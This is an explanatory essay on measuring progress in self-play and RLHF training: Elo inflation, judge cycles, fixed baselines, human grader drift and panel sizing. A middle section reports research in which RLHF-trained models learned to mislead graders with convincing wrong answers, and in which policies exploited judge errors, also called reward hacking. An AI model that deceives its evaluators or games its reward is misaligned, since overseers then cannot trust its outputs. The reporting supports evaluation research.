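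Training against ancestors can widen the gap between beating them and beating other opponents. Miconi and Channon describe an earlier experiment by Nolfi and Floreano in which some robots trained against every previous champion and others only against recent ones. The first group became better at beating its own ancestors, but in the more complex settings it tended to lose to the second group, because its training had fitted it to the past champions of a single run.

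In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) compared four methods of training predator and prey robots, with ten runs of each. Three of the methods drew opponents from an archive of earlier robots. The fourth trained robots against ten of the 80 current opponents, then kept them only if they outperformed existing robots against all 80. All four methods produced global progress in the long run, but only the fourth did so without setbacks. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards quick captures, its best predators averaged 0.57 against prey from all four methods, compared with 0.28 for those from the simplest archive method. However, one of these predators spun harmlessly on the spot when a certain prey moved back and forth.

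In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. In each round, the model evolves a program to beat all its predecessors, and the researchers then test that program against human-written programs kept out of training. Programs from single-round runs together beat or matched 283 of 294 human programs, but a typical one beat only about 28 per cent of them. With more rounds, individual programs became more general. Training against ancestors therefore led to wider progress here, but the researchers needed opponents from outside the lineage to show it.

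### How 55 per cent becomes 88 per cent

Game researchers usually summarise results with Elo ratings, which give each player one number. If player 1 beats player 2 with probability p, the difference between their ratings is:

E₁ − E₂ = 400 log₁₀[p / (1 − p)]

If each new policy wins 55 per cent of its games against the previous version, it gains about 35 Elo points per round. Ten rounds add up to 349 points, or odds of (0.55/0.45)¹⁰, which is about 7.4 to 1. The final policy should therefore beat the first in 88 per cent of games.

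But the 88 per cent is a prediction, because the first and last versions have not played each other. It depends on the advantages adding up and on each 55 per cent being real. A direct match could be much closer, for three reasons.

A judge's preferences can form a *cycle*. Suppose it slightly prefers detailed essays to concise ones, essays with anecdotes to detailed ones, and concise essays to those with anecdotes. A policy that starts with concise essays could win 55 per cent of its comparisons in every round by moving from one style to the next. After nine rounds, it would be writing the same concise essays as at the start, but its rating would have risen by 314 points.

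*Lucky winners* also inflate the total. Many projects promote a new version only if it wins a qualifying match. If promotion requires winning 55 per cent of 400 independent games, a candidate exactly as strong as the current version qualifies about 2.6 per cent of the time. Among 40 such candidates, the chance that at least one qualifies is about 65 per cent. Promoting it adds at least 35 points to the rating without any improvement in strength, and no later match removes them.

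Finally, *the judge's standards may have changed*. In a loop with shared weights, each round's judge may favour the style the policy has just learned. Every new version then wins under its own judge, though a single fixed judge might have scored all ten matches even. Board games don't have this problem because their rules do not change, so any inflation in their ratings comes from the other two causes or from the choice of opponents.

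### What happened to the ratings of game-playing programs

The clearest example comes from Go. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained a program on a small board and promoted each new network if it won at least 55 per cent of 400 games against the current one. The ratings from these matches started at zero, for a network that played at random, and reached 4,720 after 56 promotions.

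The researchers then played the program against networks from SAI, another Go project whose scale also starts at zero for random play. The final network won 48 per cent of its games against a SAI network rated about 3,000. A rough recalibration put it at 2,950, about 1,770 points below its earlier rating. The researchers attribute the bias to estimating each new network's strength only from its promotion match.

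Between the 52nd and 56th promotions, the uncorrected rating rose by 146 points, or about 37 per promotion, barely more than the 35 points that correspond to a 55 per cent win rate. Each network had therefore only just qualified, and luck matters most in such narrow passes. On the recalibrated scale, the researchers saw no relevant improvement over the last 400,000 training games, which included these promotions.

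SAI's developers had expected this problem, so they used a different procedure. *SAI* (2019) reports that ratings based only on matches with the previous version are believed to inflate, particularly when a project also requires candidates to win before promotion. SAI promoted every new network without a test. To rate the networks, the developers matched each one with others 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 12 generations away, and some also with a slowly changing panel of 16 networks or with networks from the project's second run. This produced about 13,000 pairings among roughly 1,000 networks. Some inflation probably remained, because the newest networks in the second run looked too strong, possibly from having played mostly weaker ones. The developers also found trios in which each network beat one of the others and lost to the third, which no set of Elo ratings can represent.

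Inflated ratings may also rank training methods in the wrong order. In *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games*, Wang, Emmerich and colleagues (2020) trained networks on small board games in four ways and compared the ratings recorded during training with the results of a tournament among all 32 final players and one random player. In Othello on a six-by-six board, ratings during training rose fastest when the network learned to predict both the best move and the winner, but networks that had learned to predict only the winner did best in the tournament. The training ratings were not on a common scale because players from different runs had never played each other.

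A shared set of opponents solves that problem. *ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) trained policies to play simulated badminton and tested saved versions against 30 fixed opponents, with 200 rallies per pairing. Later versions usually beat earlier ones, but some did well against recent opponents while remaining vulnerable to an older style. Ding also compared two training schedules, starting both from the same policies and linking their ratings through the common opponents. Training mostly against recent versions stopped helping after about 3 million steps, while adding a wider range of older opponents kept the ratings rising until 5 or 6 million.

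Even 200 rallies between evenly matched players leave a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. That is too wide to distinguish a 55 per cent win rate from an even match in a single pairing, so Ding relies on large differences that persist across the whole pool.

### Ratings depend on who is in the pool

A fixed pool keeps the opponents from changing, but the rating still depends on which opponents are in the pool. In *Leela Zero Score*, the final network won 98.5 per cent of its games against a SAI network rated about 2,000, which implies a rating of 2,727. It won 15.5 per cent against one rated about 3,500, which implies 3,205. With 200 games per opponent, chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 480 points.

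Elo can also go wrong when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent, and A beats C 90 per cent. These results all fit the order A, B, C. But adding the two small rating differences, between A and B and between B and C, predicts that A will beat C only 57 per cent of the time, which greatly understates the gap. A direct match between A and C is therefore useful whether the indirect estimate is too high or too low.

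Near-copies in the pool can also skew a policy's win rate, and they are common in self-play because neighbouring versions of a policy are often almost the same. Suppose detailed essays beat essays with anecdotes 70 per cent of the time, essays with anecdotes beat a third style 70 per cent of the time, and the third style beats detailed essays 70 per cent of the time. Against a pool of eight detailed essays and one with anecdotes, the third style wins 66 per cent of the time. Against one detailed essay and eight with anecdotes, it wins 34 per cent. A pool made from the last ten rounds of a loop may contain ten variations on a single style, and a policy can score highly by learning to beat that style.

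Ratings from different pools are not comparable either. *Impartial Games* (2022) warns of this for its own ratings, which rate a program for the game Nim against all its predecessors.

Ratings also depend on how researchers calculate them. Some researchers update ratings after every game, with a constant K that sets how far one result can move a player. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested an agent on a public server for an online strategy game. Using the same games, the lower bound on the agent's lead over the other players was +66 points with K set to 10, −7 with K at 20, and −102 with K at 40. With K at 20, counting only the 571 players who had played at least 100 games raised the bound to +17. A frozen policy's strength doesn't change, so developers of a self-play loop don't need to give recent games more weight. They can fit all the results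 at once, so that the order of the games doesn't affect the ratings.

A pool can also become too easy. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) rates game-playing programs against frozen opponents and adds one imaginary draw to each record, because a program that won every game would otherwise have an infinite rating. Under this rule, a program that wins 100 out of 100 games against average opponents is rated 921 points above them, and one that wins 1,000 out of 1,000 is rated 1,320 points above them. The difference comes only from the number of games played. The study also used results against the pool as feedback while improving the programs so, as the paper acknowledges, its scores do not measure performance against unseen opponents.

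In a few games, a perfect player can serve as a fixed reference point. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) sets a perfect Hex player's rating to zero and rates other players relative to it. This works badly for weak players, who lose nearly every game to a perfect player even as they improve. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) therefore weakens a perfect Connect Four player by different amounts, so that policies at every level have an opponent they sometimes beat.

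Without a perfect player, researchers may have to extend a human rating scale through self-play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that the Go program KataGo rates about 2,738 on a human scale when it plays without looking ahead. In games between versions of KataGo, looking ahead added 1,762 points, for a total of 4,500, over 600 points above the best human. The paper states that this estimate assumes transitivity, meaning that advantages over one opponent carry over to others. The assumption is risky because, in the paper's main result, opponents trained specifically to exploit KataGo beat it.

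Essay writing has no perfect player, and preferences between essays can be cyclic. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) rates language-model agents in subjects without checkable answers. It starts with Elo, then adds AlphaRank, which can represent cycles, and a model that treats draws separately. A simpler check is to print the full table of win rates between versions. If version 8 beats version 5 and version 5 beats version 2, but version 2 beats version 8, self-play has cycled, whatever the average rating.

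### Fixed baselines for language models

The best-known tests of open-ended answers use a pool with one member. AlpacaEval 2 compares each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Arena-Hard, which uses more difficult prompts, originally used an early version of GPT-4. Because the opponent is fixed, a policy's score on these tests cannot rise merely because the opponent got worse, which can happen when a policy plays only its predecessor.

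*Self-Rewarding Language Models* reports results from both methods. When GPT-4 judged the models head to head, the second scored 71.9 per cent against the first and the third scored 67.6 per cent against the second, counting ties as half. Together, these results put the third model 291 Elo points above the first, which implies that it would win 84 per cent of the time. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares every model with the same baseline answers, the win rate rose from 9.9 per cent for the first model to 20.4 per cent for the third. That is a gain of 147 Elo points, which implies that the third model would beat the first only 70 per cent of the time.

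Both methods show a gain, but it is twice as large in Elo points under one as under the other. The difference may be due to the tests rather than inflation, since they used different prompts and treated ties differently. The models may also have improved in ways that affected comparisons with each other more than comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. A natural way to check would be to match the first model against the third on the same prompts.

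Baselines eventually become too weak and have to be replaced. The first version of AlpacaEval used answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and AlpacaEval 2 replaced them with GPT-4 Turbo's. Arena-Hard's second version switched to o3-mini for its hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. Scores from before and after such a change are not comparable, even though the benchmark keeps its name.

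Suppose a policy's win rate against the old baseline rises from 90 to 95 per cent. Against a new baseline that is 400 Elo points stronger, the same improvement would raise the win rate from 47 to 66 per cent, which looks far more impressive. If a paper tested the original policy against the old baseline and the improved one against the new baseline, the reported win rate would fall from 90 to 66 per cent, and the improvement would look like a decline.

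This conversion assumes that the Elo model holds. It's safer to save every policy's answers and have the judge compare them all with the new baseline. If that requires too many comparisons, developers can compare a sample of old policies with both baselines, much as Ding linked two training schedules through common opponents. Several linking policies are better than one, because a single policy's style may suit one baseline and not the other.

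Results from different judges also aren't directly comparable. For example, R-Zero and G-Zero appeared to fail under one AlpacaEval 2 judge and to succeed under another. Each result therefore needs to be reported with the prompts, the baseline and the exact version of the judge.

Developers who repeatedly use a single baseline to choose between versions of a policy may also end up with a specialist, like the single-round programs in Core War. Such a policy would exploit GPT-4 Turbo's habits more reliably than it writes good answers. Baselines from several different models make this specialization harder, and developers can hold one of them back until the end.

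### Both answers, both orders, one judge

A loop that gives each round's answers an absolute mark can avoid part of the inflation by having one version of the judge compare old and new answers directly. If the judge has become more lenient toward all answers, neither side gains an advantage. In the example grid, this would remove the 0.12 of leniency toward all answers, but not the 0.04 of extra leniency toward the new policy.

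The order of the answers can also create a false gain. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time, and a program always shows it the new answer first. A policy that never improves would win 60 per cent of its comparisons in every round. Its Elo rating would rise by about 70 points a round, or 704 after ten rounds.

Showing each pair in both orders removes this advantage. The new answer wins 60 per cent of the time when it comes first and 40 per cent when it comes second, for an average of 50. If the new policy's true win rate is 55 per cent, the same bias would produce about 65 per cent in one order and 45 in the other, averaging almost exactly 55.

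Many studies count a pair as a tie when the two orders give different verdicts. This is reasonable, but a judge with strong position bias will produce many ties, which pull the win rate towards 50 per cent and can hide a real gain. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately lets readers see whether a score near 50 per cent comes from evenly matched policies or from a judge whose verdicts often change with the order.

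Developers should also compare versions that are far apart. Ten rounds produce eleven versions, including the original, which form 55 pairs. With 300 prompts and both orders, comparing every pair takes 33,000 verdicts. Comparing only versions one, three or ten rounds apart takes 19 pairs and 11,400 verdicts. If developers can run only one extra match, the first version against the last is the most useful because it directly tests the 88 per cent prediction. With that many prompts, the margin of error is at most about 6 points, so the match would easily distinguish 88 per cent from 60.

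That match still measures only historical progress. To look for global progress, developers can run the loop again from a different random seed and match each run's final policy against the other run's earlier versions, as Miconi and Channon did with their creatures. Policies that beat only their own ancestors have probably learned something peculiar to their run. But if both runs trained with the same judge, they may have learned the same bad habit, such as padding their answers, and a judge that favors that habit would show progress in every match. Length-controlled win rates correct for padding, and public votes bring in a different set of preferences.

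## Human panels and the drift of human graders

Several language models can all be wrong in the same way when they confirm a gain. A human panel whose ratings are held out of training adds preferences that did not come from a model. But people also disagree, overlook errors and change their standards, so developers have to check the panel as well as the policy.

### Three judges of one chatbot

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained five successive versions of a chat model with human feedback. Each week, people compared new pairs of answers, and the researchers used these comparisons, about 1.4 million in all, to retrain the reward models that scored the next version. The reward models therefore changed throughout, but unlike the judge in most self-play loops, they kept receiving new human labels.

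Llama 2's developers measured its progress by comparing its answers with ChatGPT's. According to their own reward models, Llama 2 had overtaken ChatGPT by about the third version. With GPT-4 as the judge, the final version had a smaller lead, with a win rate above 60 per cent. Human graders then compared the largest model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts, with three graders for each. Llama 2 won 36 per cent of these comparisons, tied 31.5 per cent and lost 32.5 per cent. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of about 52 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 1.3 points. These win rates correspond to an Elo lead of at least 70 points with GPT-4 as the judge and about 12 points with human graders.

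GPT-4 and the human panel judged different sets of prompts, and the panel's set had no coding or reasoning tasks, which may explain part of this difference. The graders also often disagreed. Their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, and it was lower for closely matched models such as these two.

Close comparisons are hard for model judges too. Meta's helpfulness reward model picked the same answer as people 80.7 per cent of the time when they had marked one answer as significantly better, but only 54.7 per cent of the time when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. If successive policies in a loop become more alike, developers will learn less from each comparison between them.

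Reading the answers also showed that the third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems, which the overall improvement had hidden. The researchers had trained it only on answers from the second version, and they largely fixed such losses by adding the best answers from all earlier versions.

### When the judge predicts more votes than people give

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, checked their judge against another model and then against people. For the first check, they split their human comparisons in half and trained a judge on each half. They used one judge to train the policy and the other, the test judge, only to score it. The two agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the training judge scored the policy higher than the test judge did, a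 sign that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the training judge.

This check needs no new labels, but both judges are trained on labels from the same crowdworkers. For example, the crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links. Judges trained on either half of the labels could pick up that preference, so a policy that invented links might raise both scores.

The second check used the crowdworkers' votes. If a judge gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, it predicts that people will prefer A with probability:

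P = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

A lead of one point therefore predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time, equivalent to a lead of 174 Elo points. When crowdworkers compared versions of the policy saved at different stages of training, the judge's predictions significantly overestimated the Elo gains.

Much of the gap came from a change of task. The judge had based its predictions on single replies added to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the competing models. When Bai and colleagues had the judge score these conversations instead, its predictions came much closer to the votes. That part of the gap looks more like a transfer gap than judge error.

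The votes also supported retraining the judge on fresh human labels. In a controlled comparison with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred a policy whose judge was trained partly on newer models' answers.

However, the crowd's membership changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues expect that its quality improved. In one test, the rating differences between models were smaller than in an earlier experiment. The main cause was a change in how the models generated text, but the crowdworkers had also been using better models and may have come to expect more, and higher expectations can hide a real gain.

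The choice of graders matters even at a single point in time. Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers preferred the same answer only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Bai and colleagues added the comparisons between models to their training data, so some of these votes did not come from a held-out panel. Meta similarly included old and new versions in the next round of annotation, so the same votes checked for regressions and supplied new training labels. Once a judge has been trained on such votes, they are no longer an outside standard for the policies that learn from that judge.

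### Wrong answers that convince people

A panel kept out of training can still accept wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards that imitated human approval. The question-answering rewards came from a model trained either on general preferences from Chatbot Arena or on people's verdicts on similar answers. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

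The researchers then asked people to judge answers from before and after training without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Graders' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
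| Questions, task-specific verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. Each question had two possible answers, so graders with an error rate of 58.5 per cent did worse than random guessing.

The graders spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But the wrong arguments had become more consistent, and the faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the graders wrote. As with Zhou's frozen judge, more errors got through because the answers had changed, and nothing suggests that the graders' standards changed.

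Researchers now dispute whether ordinary training would have the same effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the policy received only a small part of each passage. According to GPT-4o, about 86 to 88 per cent of these shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passages, so it could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded, and the policy had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

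Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used general preferences with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent along with the judge's score. They then shortened the passages again and hid them from the judge, but kept the newer model and the step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the judge's score rose. The missing text accounts for most of the lost accuracy, but the older model or its prompts must also have contributed to the original result. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, but they would be surprised if similar flaws explained most of the programming result.

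Wen and colleagues' reply appears in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argue that developers with limited computing power commonly shorten texts, and that withholding the passage imitates the situation of real graders, who often cannot check long sources.

The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. They dispute how strong the effect is in ordinary training with paid graders. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives some evidence that the problem extends beyond one experiment. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's answers received the evaluator's top rating, but misleading language also increased. On political questions, for example, weasel words rose by about 9.8 per cent and unverified claims by 4.2 per cent.

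The disputed conditions are realistic for open-ended self-play. A judge that grades an essay about a book without access to the book can reward only plausibility. A human panel will have the same weakness unless it has the sources and enough time to use them. Wen and colleagues' graders had three minutes for passages that would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace.

### How examination bodies check their graders

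Examination bodies have long had to compare marks that different people gave in different years. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) defines rater drift as a change in how graders interpret and use established criteria. This is the human version of referee drift, and examiners look for it with their own equivalent of the anchor set.

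The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) uses *trend scoring*, which compares current graders' scores on a pool of answers from an earlier assessment with the original scores. In 2020, for instance, graders re-scored reading answers that nine-year-olds had written in 2012 (NCES, *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*).

Some disagreement between graders is normal. To measure it, NAEP has a second grader score 5 per cent of current answers in large state samples and 25 per cent in smaller national ones. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs the assessment, says that agreement across years should be close to the agreement between graders in the earlier year. If two graders in 2012 gave the same score to 85 per cent of answers, agreement of 84 per cent in 2020 would be reassuring, while 70 per cent would suggest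 drift. The expected level depends on the task. Agreement should approach 100 per cent on a simple two-point mathematics question, but 60 per cent is acceptable for complex writing on a six-point scale.

The choice of which old papers to re-score can create the appearance of drift. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an extreme example in which every re-scored paper has an equal chance of getting 1 or 2, whatever its first score. The graders behave identically in all three rows of this table.

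| Papers first scored 1 | Papers first scored 2 | First average | New average | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |
| 10 | 90 | 1.9 | 1.5 | Stricter |
| 80 | 20 | 1.2 | 1.5 | More lenient |

The averages move because some papers got their first score by luck. A paper with a high score was probably a little lucky, so a second reading will tend to lower the score. An anchor set for a model judge has the same problem if the judge's marks vary between readings and developers choose anchors by their first mark. A set of mostly highly rated essays will make the next judge seem stricter.

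One remedy is to choose the old papers at random, as Li and Brown did in *A Trend-Scoring Study for the TOEFL iBT Speaking and Writing Sections* (2013). Another is to group the papers by first score and compare each group's new scores with its second readings from the original year. Suppose papers first marked 5 got an average of 4.6 from second graders that year. If this year's graders also give them an average of 4.6, there is no sign of drift, even though the average is below 5.

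Donoghue and Sgammato tested this comparison in simulations with 50 to 1,000 papers. It gave false alarms in about 2 per cent of cases, however they chose the papers, and its best version detected 79 per cent of the simulated changes. An ordinary paired t-test worked well when the sample matched the original distribution of scores, but it gave far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers of papers at each score.

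### Estimating each grader's severity

When many graders share the work, examiners can also estimate how strict each one is. A many-facet Rasch model treats the choice between two neighbouring marks as a contest between the essay's quality and the grader's severity:

log [P(higher mark) / P(lower mark)] = quality − severity − difficulty of the step

The last term allows some steps on the scale, such as from 4 to 5, to be harder than others. Researchers look for drift by estimating a separate severity for each grader in each period. If an essay has an even chance of getting the higher of two marks, a rise of 0.5 in the grader's severity lowers that chance to 38 per cent.

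The model can separate answer quality from grader severity only if some answers are shared between batches and between graders. Suppose a panel grades old answers in March and new ones in June. Adding 0.5 to the quality of every June answer and 0.5 to every grader's June severity leaves all the predicted marks unchanged, so the same marks could come from better answers graded more harshly or from equally good answers graded as before. Including old answers in the June batch resolves this, because their quality has not changed. Different graders also need to mark some of the same answers, or the model may attribute a strict grader's low marks to weak answers. *Evaluating human scoring using generalizability theory*, by Bimpeh, Pointer and colleagues, reports that UK examinations routinely use double or multiple marking to monitor graders.

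Graders can change in ways other than severity. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (2009) applied a Rasch model to essays from the 2002 Advanced Placement examination in English literature to look for graders whose accuracy or use of the scale changed. A grader who starts to avoid the highest and lowest marks might keep the same average but separate good essays from bad ones less clearly.

The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes adjusting marks for measured drift after other graders have re-scored a representative sample. But such corrections go out of date. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* (Harik, Clauser and colleagues, 2009) studied a clinical skills examination for doctors in the United States. Estimates of each examiner's severity became much less useful over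 months, and in some cases adjusting for them may have done more harm than good. Developers who correct a panel's marks should therefore re-estimate each grader's severity for every grading session.

### Criteria that change during grading

Graders may also change their criteria as they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) call this *criteria drift*. While building a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's answers, they noticed that people need criteria to grade answers but also discover criteria by grading them. Some criteria depended on the answers people had seen, so nobody could have written a complete list in advance.

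A human panel's standards are likely to change during self-play because later policies may write in ways that earlier ones did not. Suppose that no essay from the first round contains an invented quotation, but a third of those from the fifth round do. The panel may add a criterion about accuracy only after it notices the problem. Its standards have improved, but its earlier marks are no longer quite comparable with its later ones. Essays from the second round may contain a few invented quotations that nobody thought to check.

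A practice session can bring out many of these changes early. The graders read a sample of answers from every round and agree on their criteria before the real grading starts. If they still revise a criterion later, they need to grade the earlier answers again. They also need to redo any human labels on an anchor set that the revision has made out of date.

### Public votes

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, collects far more human judgments than most developers could afford. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the site combines these votes into ratings. But the pool of voters changes over time, and voters choose their own prompts. If more programmers visit in June than in March, a model that is good at programming can gain rating points without changing.

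The competing models also change. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could test several private versions of a model and withdraw scores they did not want to publish. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each have a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

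Access to the votes and prompts was also uneven. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google received 19.2 per cent of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent. In an experiment, a limited amount of additional data from the site raised a model's score on Arena-Hard, whose prompts resemble the site's, by up to 112 per cent relative to its earlier score. The paper interprets this as overfitting to the arena. Some of the gain could be real, since a model may learn to handle the kinds of request the site's users make, but it may not extend to other users.

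The paper also finds that withdrawing models made the rankings less reliable. After a model is withdrawn, newer models can be compared with it only indirectly, through models that were compared with both, and these comparisons can be wrong when preferences form cycles.

A public rating is therefore weak evidence about small changes between rounds. It is more informative if two policies from the same loop are on the site at the same time, because they face similar voters and prompts. For the comparison to be fair, developers also have to enter both policies regardless of their early results and avoid training on the votes.

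### Building a panel that can detect a gain

The simplest way to deal with changes in a panel's standards is to have one panel grade the answers from all rounds together after training has finished. The graders should see the answers in random order, without knowing which round each came from. If the graders become stricter while grading, answers from every round are affected about equally.

Developers who need results during training can hold a grading session after each round and include answers from the original policy and some intermediate ones. As with model judges, showing graders old and new answers side by side corrects for differences in severity but not for changes in taste, so developers should repeat some of the old pairs in several sessions.

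Repeated pairs also show how much of the disagreement is noise. Suppose graders reverse 20 per cent of their verdicts when they see a pair again in the same session, and 35 per cent when the pair is from an earlier session. With 100 repeats of each kind, the difference is about 2.4 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that the graders' preferences have moved. The original labels can then help show in which direction.

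The number of comparisons depends on the size of the gain. Suppose that people truly prefer the new policy's answers 55 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this with a test at the 5 per cent level, developers need about:

n = 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 785 votes

Here 0.25 is the variance of a single vote between evenly matched answers, and 0.05 is the distance from an even result. Detecting a true win rate of 60 per cent would take 196 votes, while 52 per cent would take about 4,900. The 50 prompts in Yuan and colleagues' human comparison give a margin of error of about 14 points. Ties increase the number of comparisons needed. If graders call 31.5 per cent of pairs ties, as in the comparison of Llama 2 with ChatGPT, getting 785 decisions takes about 1,150 comparisons.

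These votes should come from 785 different prompts if possible. Several votes on one prompt give less information than the same number spread across different prompts, because graders tend to agree. If two graders agree 63 per cent of the time, as Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers did, and each answer is equally likely to win, the correlation between their votes is 2 × 0.63 − 1 = 0.26. By the formula used earlier for correlated judges, three graders are then equivalent to about two independent votes. With three graders per prompt, the panel would need only 398 prompts but 1,194 votes, about 50 per cent more than with one grader per prompt. Developers can keep the number of votes down by using one grader for most prompts and several for a smaller set, which still lets them measure disagreement.

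The number of graders matters as well as the number of votes. In Bai and colleagues' project, about 20 prolific crowdworkers at one stage accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the data. Suppose that some people like the new policy's style more than others, so that its true win rate varies between graders with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With R graders who share n votes equally, the variance of the measured win rate is:

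0.10² / R + 0.24 / n

The first term comes from the choice of graders, so more votes from the same people do not reduce it. To detect the 55 per cent win rate with the same reliability as before, the total must be no more than 0.05² / 7.85, or about 0.00032. A panel of 100 people would need about 1,100 votes, or 11 each. A panel of 40 would need about 3,500 votes, or 88 each. With 31 graders or fewer, no number of votes could show what people in general prefer with that reliability, because the first term alone would exceed the limit.
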